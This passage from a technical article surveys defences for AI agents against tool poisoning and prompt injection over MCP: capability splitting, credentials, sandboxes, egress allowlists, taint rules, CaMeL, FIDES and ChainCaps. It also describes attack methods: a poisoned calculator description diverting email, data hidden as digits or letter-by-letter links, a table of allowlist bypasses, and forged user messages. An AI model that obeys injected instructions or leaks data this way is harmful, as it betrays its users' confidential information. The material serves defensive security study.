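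Anthropic gives no separate figure for poisoned tool descriptions. Auto mode also includes a probe that looks for injected instructions, but Anthropic says it scans tool results and other outside content, and tool descriptions reach the model by a different route. So the reviewer may be the only part of auto mode that could stop the diverted email.

Several products are replacing approval prompts with review by a model. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Cursor's *MCP integrations* describes a similar default since version 3.6, in which a safety classifier reviews calls to MCP tools, except for tools the user has allowed, which run immediately. In Claude Code, too, most of the user's own permission rules apply before the reviewer. If the user has already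 allowed `send_email`, neither product's reviewer will check the address, so tools that can send, delete or pay should stay off lists of allowed tools.

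## Limiting what a misled agent can reach

Reviewers, models and users all miss some attacks, so defenders must also plan for an agent that has already obeyed a poisoned description. At that point, only limits on what the agent can read, call and contact can prevent harm.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

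- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text that an attacker can influence;
- a way to send data out.

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. Willison prefers this to filters that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. Some people at Anthropic are more optimistic about the alternatives. After no attack succeeded against the company's newest models in Claude Code's auto mode, Thariq Shihipar suggested that Anthropic should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation first, and still looks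 for ways to run agents without access to anything that could cause harm.

Users can easily combine the three conditions by accident, because each MCP server they add may supply a different one. The MCP maintainers therefore treat risk as a property of the whole session. They cite a demonstration that combined a hostile calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine.

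The three conditions describe theft, but a misled agent can also delete files or pay a bill. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes a broader rule from Tim Kellogg. Kellogg labels a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take a critical action, and configures the agent so that it never mixes the two. He used a language model to label about 200 tools.

In Kellogg's scheme, the calculator is red because its unreviewed third-party server supplies untrusted content. The model reads its description as soon as the host lists the tools, even if the agent never calls the tool. Anyone labelling tools could easily miss this because the calculator returns only a number.

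### Splitting the mail, the files and the calculator

Suppose the agent that sends Thursday's minutes also has a file server, which can read a folder of minutes, contracts and suppliers' invoices. The mail server can only send mail. The calculator runs on its author's machine.

| Server | Private data | Untrusted content | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files (`read_file`) | Yes | Yes, in documents written by outsiders | No |
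| Mail (`send_email`) | No | No, if the user trusts its description | Yes, to any address |
| Calculator (`add`) | No | Yes, in its description | Yes, in the arguments |

The calculator and the file server are enough to steal a file, even without the mail server. The calculator's description can tell the agent to read a contract and pass it to `add`. Even if `add` accepts only numbers, the agent could encode the text as digits unless the host limits how long the numbers can be. A single server can also meet all three conditions. Willison points out that GitHub's server could read public reports written by strangers, read private code, and publish that code.

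The user could instead put the files and mail in one session and the calculator alone in another:

| Attack | One session | Two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The calculator's description diverts the minutes | Possible | Prevented |
| The calculator's description sends a contract to its author | Possible | Prevented |
| A supplier's invoice tells the agent to email a contract to a stranger | Possible | Possible |
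| The calculator returns a false total | Possible | Possible |

To stop the invoice attack as well, the user would have to separate the files from the mail, and then the agent could no longer send the minutes from the folder.

The split also makes some ordinary work slower. If the user wants the agent to add up the invoices and email the total to Dana, someone has to copy the amounts into the calculator's session and the total back out. A host could automate the copying by passing back only the number, since any text could contain the calculator's instructions. The calculator's author would learn the invoice amounts either way.

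The two sessions also must not be able to pass data to each other. Dongol models SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT that security researcher Johann Rehberger published in 2024. A web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, and ChatGPT then loaded that instruction into every later conversation. A shared memory, or a folder that one session writes to and the other reads, would reconnect the calculator to the mail in the same way.

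### Narrow credentials

A credential such as a password or access key determines what a service will do for whoever holds it. The file server could have a key that can read only one folder, and the mail server could have an account that can send only to addresses inside the company. The service enforces these limits, so they apply even when the model has been misled. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits.

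A narrow credential doesn't stop an agent from misusing the access it still has. If Dana works for another company, the mail account has to allow messages to outsiders, so a misled agent could also use it to email the attacker.

A limit also has to apply to the account the agent runs under, not just to one tool. PromptArmor demonstrated this in November 2025 on Antigravity, Google's code editor. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to a file of secret keys, so the misled agent read it with a command-line tool.

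### Sandboxes

An unrestricted command-line tool gives a misled agent all the user's privileges, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out. A sandbox limits which files and connections commands can access. The operating system typically enforces these limits, whichever command the agent chooses.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. If the calculator runs locally in a sandbox, its code can't read the user's files. But its description can still make the agent divert the minutes, because the mail server that sends them is outside the sandbox. Sandboxing the agent's own commands leaves the same gap, since calls to remote servers don't pass through the sandbox.

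Some designs, such as IsolateGPT, isolate tools from one another. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), which proposes generating trustworthy tool descriptions, discusses this system. IsolateGPT aims to stop a malicious tool from acting through harmless ones, but it can't prevent harm inside the malicious tool. For example, if a user gives a malicious calculator confidential figures to add, the calculator's author still gets them.

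### Restrictions on network destinations

Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out usually the easiest of the three conditions to remove, because the agent can still read and reason about everything it could before. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing requests. OpenAI says injected text can still affect an answer's accuracy. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends the mode for people at elevated risk and acknowledges that it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison infers that the default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

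A list of permitted destinations is only as good as its weakest entry. Willison has collected several cases in which researchers got data out despite one:

| Product and date of report | What the rule permitted | How data could still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Images from listed domains, one of which had expired | The researchers registered the expired domain and received data in requests for an image |
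| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Listed sites, including a public service that logs requests | The agent visited an address on that service with the stolen data in it |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Listed domains, including Anthropic's own | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
| Claude's web-fetch tool, July 2026 | Addresses from the user, from search results or from pages already fetched | A page offered a link for each letter, and the agent spelled out the user's name |

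Salesforce corrected its list and added a new control. Anthropic stopped the fetch tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

An agent can leak data without contacting the attacker. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, loading its images could send data to an outside site.

Dongol shows that an agent can leak a little information even when its list of permitted addresses contains only one harmless address. An injected instruction could tell the agent to fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0.

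None of these restrictions would keep Thursday's minutes from the attacker. The host contacts the mail server, which is a permitted destination, and the attacker's address is in the call's arguments. A defender who lets an agent send email needs to restrict recipients as well as network addresses.

### Rules that tighten after untrusted content arrives

A host can leave an agent's tools available until the agent reads something untrusted, then block the dangerous ones or ask for approval. The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe a version in which the host marks the session as tainted after a tool that sees untrusted data runs. This version would miss the calculator, which never runs, unless the host treated the session as tainted from the moment it loaded the calculator's description.

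Dongol's main results leave out tool poisoning, but an appendix models both attacks that Invariant Labs demonstrated on Cursor, the theft of an SSH key and the diverted email. It treats the tool descriptions as untrusted text that the agent reads first. If the host disables only the server that supplied them, the email is still diverted, because the trusted mail server sends it. The host can prevent this by disabling every tool except the one that writes to the user's chosen recipient, provided it does so as soon as the descriptions arrive.

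The appendix gives the mail server a separate sending tool for each recipient, which makes it simple to block all the others. A real `send_email` takes the address as an argument, so the host would have to check that argument. The proof also assumes that a trusted program carries out a plan fixed in advance. In Invariant's experiment, the model itself chose the call and changed the address. The same rule would block that call, so the attacker would get nothing, but Dana wouldn't get the minutes either.

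The protection also depends on when the agent loses and regains its tools. In one of Dongol's examples, the agent gives up its sending tool after it reads a hostile email but before it reads a secret. The attacker can still obtain whatever was in the agent's memory from earlier sessions. In another, the host gives the tool back while the hostile email is still in the context, and the agent sends the next secret. The host should therefore restore tools only in a fresh session. For a poisoned description, a fresh session helps only if the host has also removed the server, because otherwise the host would load the description again.

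This restriction makes some tasks impossible. For example, an agent that loses its sending tool when it reads an email can't reply to that email.

### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

Several research designs try to keep more of the agent's usefulness by controlling how untrusted text can affect it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date from an email. A hostile email can therefore corrupt the date but can't add a call. CaMeL also tags every value with its source and who may read it, and checks those tags against a policy before each call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

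According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest". Dongol found a remaining leak in a model of CaMeL's normal mode. If the program sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the second model's answer, a corrupted answer can reveal something private, even though each message passes the tag check. CaMeL's designers intended its strict mode to close this gap.

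Like other designs that plan first, CaMeL is vulnerable to tool poisoning if its planning model reads tool descriptions written by the suppliers. The planner could then write the attacker's address into the program as though the user had supplied it. To resist tool poisoning, CaMeL would need its planner to read only descriptions that someone the user trusts has written or checked.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. The labels stay with the data from one step to the next. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the planning model only the name. If the next step depends on whether an email asks for a meeting, a separate model can read the email and return only yes or no. FIDES then applies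 fixed policies to allow or block consequential tool calls.

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. With policies, none did, against either FIDES or the basic agent. The difference was in how many ordinary tasks each could still finish:

| Tasks completed, with no attack | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
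|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES completed more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, but about 34 percentage points fewer than an unprotected agent. Some of the failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies exist to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variable names. FIDES did better with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, completing 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, so the gap with an unprotected agent might be smaller for a current model.

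Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so their result doesn't cover tool poisoning. Labelling the descriptions as untrusted would make the policies block consequential calls in every session, because the planner reads the descriptions at the start. The confidentiality labels might still help, because they depend on the data and not on why the model made the call. If the label on a file of minutes listed its permitted readers, a policy could block sending the file to anyone else.

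ChainCaps, from Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, builds on this idea of following the data. It is a program that sits between the agent and its MCP servers and gives each piece of data a budget, meaning the set of destinations it may still reach. When a tool combines several inputs, the result keeps only the destinations that all of them allow:

**B(output) = Pass(tool) ∩ B(input 1) ∩ … ∩ B(input k)**

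Here B is a budget, and Pass(tool) is the largest budget the tool's output can have. If the agent summarizes a display-only salary file together with public news that it may send anywhere, it can display the summary but not email it. ChainCaps can't determine which words in the context influenced the model, so it also limits later outputs by the budgets of everything the model has read.

The researchers ran 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones three times on each of five models. ChainCaps cut attack success rates from 25.2–67.8 per cent to 0–4.8 per cent, and the agents still completed 96–100 per cent of the ordinary tasks. However, it wrongly blocked 45 per cent of harder ordinary tasks, or 20 per cent if it reset the context's budget between tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved scripts and command-line tools, where ChainCaps can't track all the data being moved.

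The results depend heavily on the manifests, the files that list each tool's sources and permitted destinations:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

Jiang and colleagues assume that the manifests are correct and the servers uncompromised. Their threat model includes hostile documents and tool results but doesn't mention poisoned descriptions. ChainCaps could still stop some damage, because it checks where data is going regardless of what misled the model. It would block the diverted minutes if their budget named the permitted recipients, but not if it allowed email to anyone. The user or host would also have to write the calculator's manifest, since a hostile supplier could declare whatever it liked. When a tool has no manifest,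 ChainCaps guesses from keywords in its name and description, which the supplier also controls.

By contrast, *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) targets poisoned descriptions directly with a design called Tool-Guard. It divides the tools into two groups and has the planner consider each group separately, so that a description can influence only the tools in its own group. Before a call runs, a checker that sees no tool descriptions compares it with the user's request and the steps already approved. If the call fails this check, Tool-Guard divides the tools differently and plans again. The check should catch an email to records@example.net when the user wrote dana@example.com, but it would have less information to compare if the user had written only "Dana".

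### Where existing defences sit

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) surveys 13 defences for MCP, including scanners, gateways and monitoring tools. It lists 49 kinds of attack and assigns each to the part of the system that could stop it earliest, such as the model, host, server or registry. The researchers judged from each defence's design which attacks it could address, but they did not test whether the defences work.

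Most defences scan tools before use or monitor them while they run. Coverage of the host was much thinner. The best product, a gateway from Lasso Security, addressed 38 per cent of the attacks that the survey assigns to the host. Ten of the 13 products addressed no attacks on network connections. Only two examined how the model chooses tools and arguments, which is where shadowing takes effect. The survey recommends stronger checks and narrower permissions in the host.

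The survey's detailed figures are less reliable. According to its summary, ToolHive, a product for running MCP servers, covers every attack at the registry level, which includes tool poisoning. But the survey's attack-by-attack list shows ToolHive as not covering tool poisoning at all. The same list shows 11 of the 13 products as covering tool poisoning, which doesn't establish that they stop it. The survey also uses "tool shadowing" to mean a tool that imitates a trusted one, so its ratings under that name don't apply to attacks like the diverted email.

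### Whether any agent can avoid being misled

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that separating instructions from data can't solve the problem, because whether an action is appropriate often depends on facts the agent can't check. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the claim is true, but if it is false, the email is an attack. A defence that ignores all claims in emails would also ignore genuine approvals.

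Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has made it seem so. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. Since it sees the same thing both times, *p* is the same in both:

**chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate action = p + (1 − p) = 1**

At least one of these errors therefore has a probability of 50 per cent or more. For example, an agent that acts 90 per cent of the time will carry out 90 per cent of such attacks, but reducing that rate to 10 per cent means blocking 90 per cent of the legitimate requests.

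The same problem can arise with tool descriptions. A company might route all outgoing mail through an archive address and say so in its mail tool's description. In Invariant's experiment, the attacker gave a similar technical reason that was false. A model that sees only the text can't reliably tell the honest description from the false one.

The proof depends on the two situations being indistinguishable, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that it doesn't show that every deployment has such a pair. Better verification can tell the situations apart. For example, a host could confirm the archive address with the company's administrator or ask the user. But the researchers argue that attackers can keep inventing new claims, and each verification method covers only some of them. They expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

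They also tested how persuasive such claims can be. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for tasks such as summaries. The attacking model revised each email after seeing how the assistant responded. In 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, the assistant eventually sent an email that the user hadn't authorised, compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. The best attacks also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases, without further changes.

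The test favoured the attacker because the attacking model could read the assistant's standing instructions, and because those instructions told the assistant to send emails when appropriate without asking the user. An assistant that had to ask the user first, or that could email only approved addresses, would have given the attacker less to exploit.

The theorem also weights the two errors equally, but a defender doesn't have to. For the mail agent, the host could refuse any recipient the user hasn't named or approved. This rule would cause a small inconvenience by blocking the company's genuine archive address until someone approved it. It would also block records@example.net, however convincing the calculator's description was. Dongol's proofs are consistent with the theorem because they don't count the legitimate tasks an agent can no longer do after losing its tools.
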